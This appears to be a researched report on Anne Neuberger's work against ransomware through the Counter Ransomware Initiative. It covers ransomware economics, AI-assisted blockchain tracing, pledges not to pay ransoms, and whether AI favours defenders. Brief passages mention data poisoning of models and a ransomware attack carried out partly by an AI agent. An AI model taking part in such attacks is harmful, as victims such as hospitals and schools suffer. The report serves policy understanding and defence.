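# Anne Neuberger's international diplomacy on AI and cybersecurity, including the Counter Ransomware Initiative

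## Who Anne Neuberger is and how the Counter Ransomware Initiative is organised

Anne Neuberger was US deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology from January 2021 to January 2025. In that post she started and led the Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI), a coalition of states and international organisations that coordinates policy and operations against ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment; the word also covers the criminal trade built on it. The coalition first met in October 2021 with just over 30 members. It had 76 by its sixth summit, in Singapore in October 2026, according to *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026). Neuberger often spoke about AI and ransomware at the same events, and from 2023 the coalition ran AI projects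 of its own.

### From the NSA to the White House

Before she entered government, Neuberger worked in finance as head of operations at the American Stock Transfer & Trust Company. She came to Washington as a White House Fellow, working for Defense Secretary Robert Gates, and then became the Navy's deputy chief management officer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Anne Neuberger*. She spent most of her career before 2021 at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect sensitive American networks. The agency made her its first chief risk officer in 2013, after press disclosures about its operations. She also ran the centre that handles its dealings with private companies, and in 2019 she became the first head of its Cybersecurity Directorate, which had 4,000 people.

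President Biden's team created the White House post for her. RUSI's profile *Anne Neuberger* credits her with primary responsibility for national policy on cyber warfare, cybersecurity, quantum technology and advanced telecommunications, but only for "components of AI policy". That qualifier is accurate, since the president's deputy chief of staff led the preparation of Biden's executive order on AI, as Neuberger explained in October 2023 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Countering the Ransomware Threat With Anne Neuberger*.

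Neuberger could not regulate anyone either. When the White House decided that pipelines, railways and water systems needed minimum cybersecurity rules, her staff had to find agencies that already had powers over safety. The Transportation Security Administration had them for pipelines, rail and aviation, and the Environmental Protection Agency had them for water. The policy could fail where an agency's powers were weak. Neuberger told the Council on Foreign Relations that a court had struck down the water requirements and that the administration would have to ask Congress for firmer authority. Making software companies liable for insecure products would probably have required Congress to act too.

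Abroad, her post let her convene governments, propose joint commitments and coordinate what American agencies offered, but it gave her no power to bind anyone. In the White House's *Joint Statement on the International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2022), CRI members promised action "in line with national law and policy" and described the coalition's operational task force as voluntary.

### How a ransomware attack earns money

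A typical attack starts with an ordinary weakness, such as a guessed password, an unpatched program or an employee who clicks on a malicious link. The intruders then encrypt the organisation's systems and demand money to unlock them (Insurance Journal, 2023). Many also copy the data first so they can threaten to publish it, which works even if the victim can restore everything from backups.

Criminals can carry out ransomware attacks without writing the software themselves. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister in charge of cybersecurity, said in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (Teo, 2025) that a criminal can get a ready-made ransomware kit for a small monthly fee, while money launderers handle the proceeds. Under this arrangement, known as ransomware-as-a-service, arresting one intruder leaves the suppliers in business.

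Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency. The criminals move the coins between accounts, called wallets, and often through mixers, services that pool many people's coins to obscure where they came from. Most criminals eventually want ordinary money, and to get it they need a virtual asset service provider, which is a cryptocurrency exchange or similar business that holds, moves or converts digital currency for customers. CSIS's *A Discussion of the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative with DNSA Anne Neuberger* (2023) is the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. In it, David Koh, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, explained that governments care so much about this step because cashing out gets slower and riskier if exchanges must check who their customers are. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, already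 recommends such checks, but countries apply them unevenly and criminals can choose the countries with the weakest checks.

Most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, which helps investigators. Blockchain analysis follows payments through that record to find who controls the money or cashes it out. The hard part is connecting a wallet to a person, which generally depends on an exchange that knows its customer's identity and a government willing to request that information.

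Neuberger said ransomware had grown because it was profitable. She told the CSIS audience that, by government estimates, American organisations had paid $1.3 billion in ransoms between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Each payment finances attacks on others, though paying can look sensible to a hospital or factory that loses money every day it stays offline. Paying may not even be the fastest way to recover. Ransom negotiators had told US officials that companies with good backups recovered in days, while those that paid and received a decryption program took weeks. This is the negotiators' account, not a controlled comparison, and companies with good backups are probably better prepared in other ways.

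Figures for the total damage deserve more suspicion. Neuberger told the Council on Foreign Relations that ransomware had cost the global economy $8.7 trillion in 2022. That would be nearly a tenth of world output that year, which is hard to believe for ransomware alone. She conceded in the same conversation that data on ransomware are hard to get. Many victims never report an attack.

Ransomware attacks also cross borders by design. Neuberger said at CSIS that attackers in one set of countries use infrastructure in another to hit victims all over the world, and that 46 percent of attacks hit the United States. The infrastructure is often somebody else's hacked computer, or a server rented in a friendly country with plenty of computing capacity. The police force that receives the complaint may therefore need one government to seize a server, another to freeze an account, and a third, which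 often refuses, to make an arrest. A safe haven is a country whose government does not act against cybercriminals working from its territory, and by 2023 Neuberger had stopped expecting Russia to act against the many who lived there. Her strategy was to go after servers and money in countries that might cooperate.

### Colonial Pipeline

Neuberger dates the change in American thinking to May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline system in the United States. Teo recalled that it stayed shut for six days and that there was panic buying and fuel shortages. White House officials discussed calling out the National Guard to move fuel.

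Until then, the new administration had been preoccupied with espionage, after Russian spies got into thousands of networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Colonial Pipeline attackers were criminals based in Russia, and they caused the kind of disruption that, as Neuberger told the Council on Foreign Relations, American planners had expected only from a hostile state in a crisis or a war. Biden asked what cybersecurity requirements the pipeline company had to meet and learned there were none.

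The attack also raised the question of what a government owes other countries when the culprits are private citizens on its soil. Biden raised this with Vladimir Putin at their Geneva meeting that summer. According to Neuberger, Putin said that this was crime and that the two countries' police should discuss it. Biden cited the norms of responsible state behaviour, voluntary rules for cyberspace that all United Nations members have endorsed, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. He argued that a state is accountable for such attacks whether its own officers or criminals on its territory carry them out. The Americans then declassified information about a suspect in St Petersburg and passed it to Moscow, and Russian police arrested a group of people on camera. Russia invaded Ukraine some six to eight weeks later, and the channel with Moscow was of little use after that.

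The shock reached other capitals. Koh admitted at CSIS that ransomware had not been a particular priority for Singapore until Colonial.

### The founding meeting

The White House convened the first CRI meeting by video on 13 and 14 October 2021, with ministers and officials from 31 countries and the European Union. Only the opening session was public. The White House did not invite Russia; officials pointed to a separate US–Russian experts group that was still discussing ransomware.

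Washington shared the work with other governments from the start. India led the discussion on resilience, Australia on disrupting criminals, Britain on virtual currency and Germany on diplomacy. On the eve of the meeting, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Virtual Counter-Ransomware Initiative Meeting* (2021), an unnamed senior official told reporters that the United States did not see this "solely as a U.S. initiative" and was delighted that four governments had volunteered to lead. HSToday later attributed words from that call to Neuberger. She has said that six other countries helped found the coalition.

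The participants agreed on little beyond the nature of the problem. In the White House's *Joint Statement of the Ministers and Representatives from the Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2021), they called ransomware "primarily a profit-seeking endeavor" and promised to tighten supervision of virtual asset service providers and to press states that shelter criminals, but they set no deadlines. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (2024) found few substantial actions in the text and judged that the real benefit was bringing together police, diplomats and financial regulators, who usually work separately. Neuberger summed up the meeting for the press by saying "it takes a network to fight a network."

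### Who runs what

In 2022 the Counter Ransomware Initiative had five working groups, including one led by Spain on partnerships with business, and its members agreed to set up a task force for operational work. By the 2023 summit they had reduced this structure to three "pillars", with the United States as secretariat. A fourth pillar, for private companies, followed in 2024.

Singapore and the United Kingdom lead the policy pillar, which deals with the business model of ransomware: ransom payments, insurance, incident reporting and the regulation of virtual assets. The pillar drafted the 2023 statement that member governments should not pay ransoms. It also writes guidance for companies and runs exercises, including a 2024 exercise on attacks on the healthcare sector.

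Germany and Nigeria lead the pillar on diplomacy and capacity building. Capacity building means training and equipping other governments to investigate, prevent and recover from attacks. For example, private firms taught a session on blockchain analysis after the 2023 summit, and Israel agreed to mentor Jordan. Jamila Akaaga Ade of Nigeria's justice ministry, who co-chaired the pillar, told the CSIS audience that training has to reach lawyers and financial officials as well as technical staff. The pillar also handles admissions. A government applies by sending a letter of intent to the two chairs, and it joins if no member objects within 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 The International Counter Ransomware Initiative*.

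The initiative's operational arm is the International Counter Ransomware Task Force, which Australia led at first and later co-led with Lithuania. Members use it to exchange technical traces of attacks, such as the internet addresses that intruders used, so that other countries can block them. According to the White House (2024), members share this information on two platforms, one run by Lithuania and Belgium and the other by Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Australia also built a members' website where a government under attack can ask the others for help. The task force has no police powers, so national agencies carry out arrests and seizures.

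Canada set up the private-sector panel in 2024 to advise members and to work out how companies and governments can share information. Public Safety Canada, a government department, leads the panel with the technology company BlackBerry. Companies see much of the evidence first because they own most of the networks under attack.

Neuberger said at CSIS that she handed these jobs to others because ransomware "really is an international problem and we wanted that leadership". Countries with more expertise could also provide their own training through the coalition, so the help did not all have to come from Washington. The arrangement has continued since she left office. CSIS's *Next Steps for the International Counter Ransomware Initiative* describes a steering committee of Australia, Germany, Singapore and the United Kingdom that was to manage the coalition in 2025. The Cyber Security Agency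 of Singapore's *Singapore Hosted the 5th Counter Ransomware Initiative Summit* (2025) reports that by that October the United States was a fifth co-chair and the summit had moved to Singapore, the first time it was held outside the United States.

### Counting the members

Speakers often call all the members "countries", which is not quite right. The totals include organisations such as Interpol, the international police body.

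| Summit | Members | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| October–November 2022 | 37 | 36 | 1 |
| October–November 2023 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| September–October 2024 | 68 | 62 | 6 |
| October 2025 | 74 | combined total only | combined total only |

The six organisations in 2024 were the European Union, Interpol, the Council of Europe, the Organization of American States, the commission of the West African bloc ECOWAS, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates training.

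Neuberger's own counts of member countries are a little high. At CSIS in 2023, just after another state had joined, she spoke of "51 countries", but a few minutes later Koh gave the breakdown as 49 countries and two entities. Her later figure of 71 countries matches none of the summit totals, and her RUSI profile gives 70. Either number could be a count of all members taken between the 2024 and 2025 summits, when the total rose from 68 to 74. Both are well above the 62 countries that attended her last summit as members.

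### Two meanings of "AI security"

Neuberger's remarks on AI combine two subjects that are easily confused. The first is AI for cyber defence, which means using AI to find software flaws, spot intrusions or trace criminal money. The second is the security of AI systems, which means protecting models, their data and their infrastructure against theft, tampering and misuse.

At CSIS, Neuberger talked mainly about using AI to improve cybersecurity. She wanted governments to test code with AI before deploying it, and to have AI learn a network's normal traffic so that it could detect intruders with fewer false alarms. Koh then raised problems with AI systems themselves. His examples were data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and bias and hallucination, which are reliability faults that don't require an attacker.

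About a week earlier, Neuberger had discussed both topics at the Council on Foreign Relations. Asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, she called it a dual-use technology and described how it could help write secure code. Asked later about governing AI, she talked about controls on the systems: knowing what data a model has learned from, keeping a human in the loop, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. She worried that hospitals and power companies would install AI before thinking about the risks, as they had with networked computers. The CRI's AI work began in 2023 with a project to trace laundered cryptocurrency, and has mostly involved using AI for cyber defence.

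## What the initiative did with AI, and whether AI favours defenders

The tracing project was a late addition to the 2023 summit. The draft joint statement that members circulated on 18 October, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2023* (2023), includes no AI project. On 30 October, the day before the summit opened, Neuberger told reporters that members would use AI to analyse the blockchain and find money tied to ransoms, according to Axios' *Governments will pledge to not pay ransomware gangs after attacks* (2023). The final text, the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2023 Joint Statement* (2023), has only a line about "launching a project to leverage artificial intelligence to counter ransomware".

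Two days after the summit, Neuberger added at CSIS that AI could search the public blockchain for laundering "across multiple coins, across multiple exchanges". She did not explain who would build the system or how anyone would judge whether it worked. The focus on laundering fits her comments earlier that year in CyberScoop's *Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats of AI*, where she placed the illicit use of cryptocurrency "at the root of ransomware".

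A second AI project never got beyond a suggestion. The White House listed cybersecurity standards, "including in areas such as artificial intelligence", among possible projects for the year after the 2023 summit. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Convenes Fourth Global Gathering to Counter Ransomware* (2024) kept the standards in the plan for 2025 but dropped the reference to AI.

At that 2024 gathering, the coalition held its first event on using AI against cyberattacks. Participants discussed tracking attackers, securing software and protecting hospital networks. They also discussed watermarking, which puts a detectable mark on AI-generated material and has more to do with disinformation than ransomware.

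The coalition appears to have published no result from the blockchain project. Neither official account of the 2024 gathering includes one, and the steering committee's summary of the 2025 summit contains nothing about AI. Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso reported that the 2026 summit ended without a joint statement or a summary. Police forces have good reasons to keep tracing methods quiet, so the lack of published results doesn't prove that the project failed, but outsiders can't tell whether it ever traced a payment.

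### How investigators follow a ransom

When a company pays a ransom in bitcoin, the public ledger records the sending and receiving wallets, the amount and the time. To use this record, investigators first have to learn that the receiving wallet belongs to criminals. The victim can tell them, because the ransom demand includes the wallet's address. Many victims keep quiet, but their banks may notice the payment anyway. Neuberger gave an example in *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, a 2026 conversation published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm she advises. She said that around the time of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the head of a large bank told her his staff could recognise ransom payments. A company that had never bought cryptocurrency would suffer a public attack, buy some, and immediately transfer it.

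The criminals then split the money among many wallets. Splitting alone hides little, because every transfer is on the ledger. Software can also group wallets whose coins are spent in the same transaction, since one person probably holds the keys to all of them. Mixers defeat that inference, because an investigator may see a hundred deposits go in and a hundred withdrawals come out, with no record of which belongs to which. Swapping bitcoin for another currency also breaks the trail, because the two currencies have separate ledgers.

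AI pattern matching could help here. A model that has learned from past laundering cases can compare the amounts, timing and shape of the transfers. If $39,800 in one currency enters a swapping service and $39,600 in another comes out four minutes later, it may well be the same money. One match is weak evidence. A program can test millions of candidate pairs and look for trails supported by many matches, but it can still only estimate the probability that a trail is correct.

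The trail becomes useful when it reaches an exchange that has verified its customer's identity. Investigators can ask the exchange to freeze the deposit while they seek a court order to seize it, and the customer's identity may lead to an arrest. They have to act before the customer withdraws the cash. But a launderer can't erase a mistake from the ledger, so investigators can later use a better model to re-examine payments made years ago.

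### What a false alarm costs

The figures in this example are invented. A gang collects a $2 million ransom and cashes it out through 200 deposits of $10,000 each at a large exchange. The exchange receives a million deposits that month, and the legitimate ones average $3,000. Its AI model flags 90 percent of the ransom deposits and only one in 1,000 legitimate deposits.

Even at that accuracy, the model flags about 1,000 honest deposits along with 180 ransom deposits, because honest deposits are so much more common. Roughly 85 percent of its alarms are false. If each alarm takes two hours to check, the exchange needs about 15 full-time staff. If it freezes the money before checking, it locks up $1.8 million of ransom and $3 million belonging to honest customers, some of whom have wages or rent to pay.

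The exchange could use a stricter setting, which in this example catches 60 percent of ransom deposits and wrongly flags one honest deposit in 20,000. Or it could check only deposits with some trail back to a known criminal wallet. Suppose 20,000 deposits have such a trail, including all 200 from the gang.

| Method (invented figures) | Ransom deposits flagged | Honest deposits flagged | Ransom money frozen | Honest money frozen |
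|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, all deposits | 180 | 1,000 | $1.8 million | $3 million |
| Stricter setting, all deposits | 120 | 50 | $1.2 million | $150,000 |
| Original setting, only deposits linked to a known wallet | 180 | 20 | $1.8 million | $60,000 |

The last row is optimistic because the model would probably make more mistakes on legitimate coins that have passed through the same mixer, which look a lot like laundered ones. Even so, a good list of criminal wallets could help more than a better model.

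Neuberger seems to have become more tolerant of false alarms. At CSIS she called them one of the hardest problems in cybersecurity. In the a16z conversation she argued that software on company networks should now shut off a suspicious account immediately, because attacks move too fast to investigate first. Sam Jones, whose company Method Security builds autonomous systems for attack and defence, warned in the same conversation that even low error rates compound when software makes so many decisions.

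### Why the freeze depends on other governments

American investigators who want to freeze an account at a foreign exchange need help from a government with legal power over the exchange, and the exchange needs to have checked who its customer is. Recommendation 15, a Financial Action Task Force standard, is meant to secure both the help and the checks. It calls on countries to license or register virtual asset service providers and supervise them under anti-money-laundering rules, which require them to verify customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Koh told the CSIS audience that these mundane rules "throw sand in the wheels" but get less attention than hacking the criminals' wallets.

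The members weakened their promise during drafting. In the October 2023 draft they had "agreed to implement" Recommendation 15, but in the final statement they "intend to implement" it. Some members did follow up. Nigeria was already talking to Singapore about how to implement the recommendation, and Albania led a project on it the following year. But Neuberger said in the a16z conversation that some countries give safe haven to exchanges that ignore the rules, much as others shelter the attackers.

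At the 2023 summit, the US Treasury pledged to share a list of wallets used by ransomware criminals with every member. A senior official said in The Record's *White House hosts Counter Ransomware Initiative summit* (2023) that governments could then alert the exchanges they supervise "to block or freeze those transactions". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Outcomes from the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative* connected the list with the AI project, which would trace money from the flagged wallets. It also described the list as already published, though the official statement contains only the pledge to share it. Criminals can open new wallets in seconds, so the list would quickly go out of date unless software could link new wallets to old ones.

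Exchanges and banks may also be slow to adopt the software. Jai Ramaswamy, the former cybercrime prosecutor who hosted the a16z conversation, said that financial firms use AI far more against fraud than against money laundering. He blamed regulation, especially the requirement to validate models, which can delay a new system by months. His firm campaigns on AI legislation and has an interest in lighter rules. Validation does cause delays, but it is also how a regulator would discover that a model would freeze honest customers' money.

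### Neuberger's case that defenders gain more

In 2023 Neuberger told a CSIS audience that she wanted defenders to be a step ahead of attackers, but that in reality they would be "nipping at the heels". Nextgov's *How the US aims to tackle the 'collective action problem' of ransomware* interpreted this as a concession that defenders would be behind attackers. Attackers were already using AI to write malware and find flaws. Neuberger wanted defenders to use AI to find and fix flaws first, and she pointed to two projects in Biden's new executive order, at the Defense and Homeland Security departments, that would do this.

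By 2026 she was more hopeful. In the a16z conversation, she argued that defence has more to gain from automation than attack because it is harder and more manual. Both begin with finding the coding errors and badly configured systems on a network, but an attacker needs only one of these, while a defender has to secure everything. Defenders also still do much of their work by hand, including piecing together data from many systems to spot unusual behaviour.

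She attached the condition that defenders have to move fast, and said those who don't will be worse off than before, because AI lets attackers "jiggle every virtual doorknob continuously". She wants chief executives to tell their security teams that waiting is riskier than making mistakes with new tools, and to protect them when something goes wrong. She also wants fewer legal barriers to sharing data about attacks, and named American health-privacy rules and the European Union's data protection law as examples.

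Cost is a large part of her case. Few companies could afford to have skilled testers attack their networks all year round, but AI agents could make that affordable. Power, water and pipeline companies could then show how likely a serious disruption was. She would also like them to be able to recover from one within four to six hours. She recalled that when Biden asked her, before the invasion of Ukraine, how likely Russian cyberattacks on the United States were, the government had no answer, partly because it could not see how well most sectors protected themselves.

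Her main example is less convincing. Change Healthcare, which handled about a third of American medical transactions, suffered a ransomware attack after intruders got in through an account protected only by a password. They then moved freely because the company had not divided its network properly. Neuberger said AI could have found both weaknesses. It probably could have, but so could an ordinary inventory of accounts. The problem seems to have been neglect of basic security more than a lack of advanced tools.

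The best argument against her starts from the same premise, that an attacker needs only one way in. A defender who repairs 95 flaws out of 100 has left five, and AI makes it easy to look for them. AI also speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up the steps that follow. Somebody has to write and test a repair, and thousands of organisations have to install it, sometimes on hospital or factory machines that they can't easily switch off. Releasing the repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Jones shares Neuberger's long-term optimism but expects "a rocky road" before then.

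### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Evidence from 2026 suggests that repairing software flaws is the bottleneck. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent.

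Both sides of the debate can cite that last figure. Most of the discoveries have not led to attacks, since about 98.6 percent of the flaws have no known exploitation. But because the total has doubled while the exploited share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to around 1,400, and a security team has to deal with each one that affects its systems.

The record on repairs offers weaker support for Neuberger's argument. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, or about 4 percent fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true share may be higher, because some reports are recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.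 Still, her argument requires defenders to fix flaws at close to the rate they find them, and they are far from doing so.

Ransomware gangs, however, seem to depend less on software flaws than this race suggests. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 security and IT leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack, attributed 18 percent of incidents to exploited flaws, down 14 percentage points in a year. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half, and stolen login details for another 23 percent. Faster patching does not stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website. Against such attacks, the AI Neuberger proposes for monitoring accounts for odd behaviour would matter more than AI that reads code.

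### What the 84 percent figure measures

In October 2026, CBS News reported a much more alarming number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). It comes from a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that manage employees' logins. According to CBS's opening sentence, 84 percent of the victims surveyed had experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. The headline describes this less precisely, as a share of attacks. The two shares can differ because many organisations in the survey were targeted more than once.

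"Linked" is also a broad term. Semperis' own page, *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), says that attacks "weaponized AI in some way", which could mean only that AI improved the grammar of a phishing email. Only 40 percent of respondents reported an "AI-based" attack, and 44 percent of victims said that attackers had exploited their own AI systems. Victims usually can't see what software the criminals used, so their answers are useful as a record of what security staff believe happened, but they aren't forensic evidence.

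CBS also cites a "former White House cyber chief" who warned that autonomous attacks are already here. This is most likely Chris Inglis, the former National Cyber Director, not Neuberger. Semperis quotes Inglis on its page and lists him as a strategic adviser.

Another vendor survey, Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026), produced a lower figure for a different question. Proofpoint attributes the effect mainly to more convincing phishing, impersonation and theft of login details. It sells email security, so it has an interest in stressing phishing, but the finding fits Sophos's figures on how attackers get in. It also fits the research collected in THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) around that summer's Black Hat security conference. That research found more speed and scale but the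 same methods. Jones said in the a16z conversation that AI had more recently become good at developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, after a year of mostly speeding up known techniques.

Attacks in which AI does much of the hacking seem rarer, but they do happen. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent. It was the first such case that Baciu's team at the security firm Bitdefender had investigated. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also described AI automating ransomware attacks. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure by 2028,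 according to *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026).

Better evidence may have to come from the AI companies, which can see some of the misuse in their own records. Ng (2026) reported in *Singapore International Cyber Week* that governments meeting privately in Singapore, in the week of the coalition's 2026 summit, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster and more openly when someone uses their systems in an attack.

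## Broad membership or strict obligations: the dispute over how the coalition should work

A government can join the CRI without taking on any binding duty, as its founders intended. At the CSIS event in November 2023, David Koh called the coalition "a big tent" and credited Washington with making this possible by directing it against criminals rather than particular states. Governments that disagree about much else can treat ransomware gangs as a common enemy. Argentina, Morocco, the Philippines and Vietnam were among those that joined in 2024, according to Proteus Cyber's *White House Pledges Major Deliverables at Ransomware Summit* (2024). Saudi Arabia, Armenia and Latvia followed in 2025. James Lewis, who chaired the CSIS event, argued in a 2025 CSIS article that many members would not have joined an initiative about Russian state hacking.

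Broad membership also has a practical use. Koh said that some of the criminals' infrastructure is in member countries. Authorities there often leave it running because they lack intelligence, skills or legal powers, and sometimes police in a neighbouring country have the missing powers. Admitting only capable governments would exclude some of the places where help is most useful.

Neuberger acknowledged to the same audience that there was "of course, a tension" between setting conditions for entry and building a broad alliance. She proposed offering training first, as the "carrots", and holding countries accountable later, starting with the members themselves. To her, accountability meant that a member should be able to freeze suspicious transactions at exchanges under its jurisdiction and find criminal servers on its territory. It should also agree if another government asks it to take a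 server down or asks permission to do so remotely. She gave no date for moving to this second stage. Koh seemed happy to wait longer, and thought the coalition could make progress without yet taking on the countries that shelter criminals.

The coalition has one condition of entry. Josephine Teo said at the 2025 summit that membership was "not a matter of ideology" but was open to any country prepared to hold ransomware criminals accountable and deny them safe harbour (Teo). Neuberger had told reporters much the same a year earlier. Yet at the 2024 summit, the leaders of the operational task force presented a separate statement on accountability and safe havens, which members could choose whether to join (Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2024). An optional statement would have added little if every member had already accepted those duties in a meaningful way.

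### The case for stricter duties

The coalition's promises give members a lot of leeway. In a 2022 joint statement, members pledged to disrupt ransomware criminals "to the fullest extent permitted" by their own laws (White House, 2022). A country whose police have no legal power to seize a foreign gang's server can therefore keep the pledge without taking the server offline.

Stricter duties could include a deadline for answering takedown requests, a minimum standard for supervising exchanges, and a public record of which members comply. They would not need a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which Lewis cites as a model because of its light structure, publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering, and banks become warier of doing business there. The CRI has adopted one of the task force's recommendations but has no comparable list.

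Membership conditions can't bind Russia, however, because it isn't a member. Pressure on safe havens is a separate question, and Neuberger spoke about it more sharply after she left office. In an interview at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, published as The Record's *Anne Neuberger on AI*, she described ransomware as "closely tied to Russia's hybrid warfare", meaning hostile pressure short of open war, such as arson and sabotage. She said that criminals in Russia had at least some protection from the state, but did not claim that Moscow chooses their targets.

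If she is right about the protection, training police in other countries deals with only part of the problem. Officers can seize a gang's servers in one country, but its members can stay in Russia and rent new ones. Britain's Cabinet Office reported in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) that most financially motivated ransomware groups that attack Britain operate from Russia. Lewis wants CRI members to work out together which lawful responses they could use against countries that shelter criminals.

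Members promised in 2022 to "increase political costs" on such countries, according to Axios' *37 governments band together against ransomware* (2022). The coalition as a whole would probably struggle to keep that promise, because its members include Brazil, India, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which have not joined the Western sanctions on Russia. If the coalition required them to punish Russia, some would probably leave, and investigators would lose their help with servers and exchanges.

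In practice, smaller groups have applied the pressure. During the week of the 2024 summit, Britain, the United States and Australia jointly sanctioned people linked to the Russian gang Evil Corp, according to the UK government's *UK and Singapore lead international action to support ransomware victims*. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Teo suggested in 2025 that the coalition give smaller groups of members more freedom to lead initiatives. This looks like the most workable compromise, since a few governments can go further without driving the others away. But it doesn't address a concern Lewis reported among a few members that continued growth will dilute the coalition's purpose and overstretch its resources.

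### How members agreed not to pay ransoms

The coalition's best-known promise came out of a conversation in Belfast, about six months before the 2023 summit. New Zealand's representatives told the other members that their government had decided not to pay ransoms. That decision covers government agencies and dates from 2021, according to *The impact of ransomware* by New Zealand's NCSC. Koh told the CSIS audience that he was "quite stunned", because he knew from operational work how hard it can be to refuse.

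When Koh asked for details, he found that New Zealand's policy was the same as Singapore's. Both governments strongly discouraged ransom payments but allowed exceptional cases. New Zealand stated the refusal first and put the exceptions in a footnote. Singapore started with the exceptions, so it never made a clear public commitment. Koh's staff spent the next six months persuading other governments to adopt New Zealand's approach.

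In the Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023), members agreed that, subject to domestic law, "relevant institutions under the authority of our national government should not pay". Neuberger described this as a commitment that member governments "will not pay ransoms", which is stronger than the text. Koh corrected that impression a few minutes later, saying, "It's not a prohibition." The number of signatories is also a little uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive reported that all 50 members had endorsed the statement, but the published text lists 46 countries and Interpol.

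In the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The Counter Ransomware Initiative Takes the Fight to Hackers* (2023), Michael Sugden, an analyst at the Washington think tank, called the pledge "closer to idealistic rhetoric than actionable policy." He objected that it had exceptions for emergencies and did not cover local governments or companies, leaving gangs plenty of targets. The published text contains no emergency exception, but Koh's explanation shows that members understood there to be one.

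Koh's example of an emergency was a hospital whose systems are locked in the middle of operations. He would leave the decision on whether to pay to the hospital's managers, who are responsible for the patients' lives. Neuberger agreed, but noted that governments most want hospitals to spend money on protection, because they are among the most heavily attacked organisations and rank near the bottom for cybersecurity. An exception might weaken their reason to do so, and criminals would learn who is still allowed to pay. Neuberger thought any rules on ransoms would probably require victims to report to the government, and she was looking at whether American public health insurance programmes could impose security standards on hospitals.

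The statement also did not address cases where criminals lock nothing but steal data and threaten to publish it. Koh thought the same principle should apply, but said members had not gone into that much detail.

The statement is modest evidence that broad membership works. Koh said that members already had "more or less the same policy position", which explains how 50 of them could agree within a year. They turned a common private policy into a public norm, but few had to change what they did. Neuberger acknowledged that such agreements get harder to reach as the coalition grows.

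### Private payments and the insurers

The statement only advises companies, which presumably pay most of the ransom money. Neuberger described their situation as a collective action problem, because a payment that makes sense for one company harms the rest. A ban could in theory solve this by getting companies in general to refuse, so that attacks stop earning money. But criminals would keep attacking until they believed that victims wouldn't pay, and some businesses might not survive in the meantime.

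Neuberger never publicly committed to a general ban on ransom payments. In 2023 she said that CRI members had been debating a ban with waivers for special cases, according to The Record's *Neuberger*, although US officials had by then decided against an outright ban of their own. At CSIS she said she wanted to reduce payments while allowing exceptions for critical organisations. Singapore discourages private payments but keeps them legal. Successive New Zealand governments have opposed a ban, arguing that it would criminalise the victim, the NZ Herald reported.

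Neuberger was blunter about insurance, writing in the *Financial Times* in October 2024 that policies which reimburse ransoms encourage payment and that this was "a troubling practice that must end". The Record's *White House official says insurance companies must stop funding ransomware payments* noted that the White House was not formally proposing a ban. She wanted insurers to make good security a condition of cover and to check that customers have it, much as a home insurer may require a fire alarm.

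The Association of British Insurers argued in ITPro's *Insurers defend ransomware payouts* that some customers would be ruined without this cover, and added that insurers already require reasonable precautions. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) called Neuberger's earlier remarks on the subject "nuanced" but regretted what it saw as the demonisation of insurers. It was concerned because insurers still found cyber risk hard to measure, and governments needed them to cover more of it.

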